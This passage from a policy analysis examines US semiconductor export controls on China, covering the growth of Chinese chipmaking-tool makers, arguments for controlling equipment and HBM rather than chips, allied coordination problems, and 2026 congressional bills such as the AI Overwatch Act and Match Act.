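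CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese makers of chipmaking tools had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support, because Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines. Their share then rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%.

These figures suggest that the controls added roughly 5 percentage points if China would have reached its target anyway, and 20 to 25 if the share would have stayed where it was. The higher estimate seems more accurate, because the target had existed for years without much result, and losing foreign suppliers gave chipmakers a reason to try domestic ones. State money also contributed. CSET expects the third phase of China's national chip fund to invest more than $47 billion, with equipment a priority.

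Other estimates of the share vary. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) puts it at 20–30%, up from about 10% three years earlier. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026), citing a Deloitte China report, puts it above 35%. All of the estimates show the share rising.

CSIS thinks the gains probably reflect tools for making older kinds of chips. Chinese firms supply about 40% of China's market for etching and thin-film deposition tools, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

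The success of China's toolmakers is a better argument against controls on equipment than against controls on AI chips, though people who want to sell more chips to China often cite it as proof that controls backfire. Chinese chipmakers choose domestic etching machines because they can't rely on getting American ones, and that would still be true if Nvidia could sell to China without limits.

### Controlling machines instead of chips

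Some analysts would rather tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than police finished chips. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, while ASML sells a few hundred lithography machines a year. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines, and three companies make nearly all the HBM outside China. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs regular visits from the maker's engineers. By restricting those visits, a government can make the machine less useful years after delivery, which it can't do with a chip.

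Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) suggests that this kind of control can work. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. But as of September 2025, CXMT, the leading Chinese HBM developer, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American equipment.

The United States controls only some of the suppliers of chipmaking equipment. McGuire (2025) told Congress that American equipment controls had slowed China, but that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched them. Advanced Chinese factories could therefore keep buying tools, parts and repairs from those countries, and American firms lost business to Dutch and Japanese competitors. He wants restrictions that cover all of China, because a list of specific factories doesn't cover new ones.

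*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found the same pattern in company sales. As American controls tightened, toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies. Between 2022 and 2024, these customers supplied 45% of the combined China revenue of four of the five toolmakers in the report. When a control moves a sale from California to the Netherlands, the United States loses revenue and China is hardly affected.

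Allied governments have reasons to resist because they would give up a large share of an important company's sales for a policy designed in Washington, and China could retaliate against them. American rules already affect Korean and Taiwanese firms. After the November 2026 rule extended licensing to advanced chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad, Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, citing the Financial Times.

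Equipment controls also take effect slowly, because the machines China already has keep working. These controls do little to limit the chips China can buy or smuggle next year. Chip controls and equipment controls therefore complement each other, although diplomatic effort is better focused on equipment if the aim is to limit China in the 2030s.

### Congress moves the other way

While the administration was approving H200 sales, many members of Congress from both parties wanted to restrict them. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026) reports that the committee's version would have let Congress review advanced chip sales as it reviews arms sales, and would have banned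 sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, endorsed a post criticising the bill for limiting the president's authority. Mast, its sponsor, dismissed another critic's objections as Nvidia's talking points. In September Nvidia and AMD reportedly asked the administration to remove such provisions from the defence bill, a tactic that had worked against Gain AI.

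This time it seems to have failed, largely because of events that had little to do with the merits. In late October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, the company under investigation over possible smuggling, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Beijing calls the allegation unfounded, and Huang has said he never believed it. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

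All of this made Nvidia a much less persuasive advocate for chip sales to China, though it didn't change the evidence about whether those sales are a good idea. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, so Republican leaders have a reason to settle the terms now. The White House added provisions to the Overwatch Act against remote access, without endorsing the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

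By 4 December the Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act had the approvals they needed to go into the defence bill, but Congress had not passed the bill. Accounts of the Overwatch Act's final terms differ. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips as powerful as Blackwell, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban. Neither describes a ban on the H200, so H200 sales could apparently continue if BIS and Congress allowed them.

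The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply controls to foreign companies if the talks failed to produce matching rules. Toolmakers won one concession in the latest draft, which would let them service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier draft would have banned that servicing.

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because Trump wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, gives at most a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures pass.

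A statute would make loosening harder, but perhaps not by much. Congress can vote to block an arms sale, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates went ahead despite Congress's votes against them. BIS would still write the detailed rules and decide how strictly to enforce them. A fixed ban on the best chips would bind a president more tightly than a congressional right to review sales, but it could outlive its usefulness, as the inspections of ordinary computers did in the 1990s.
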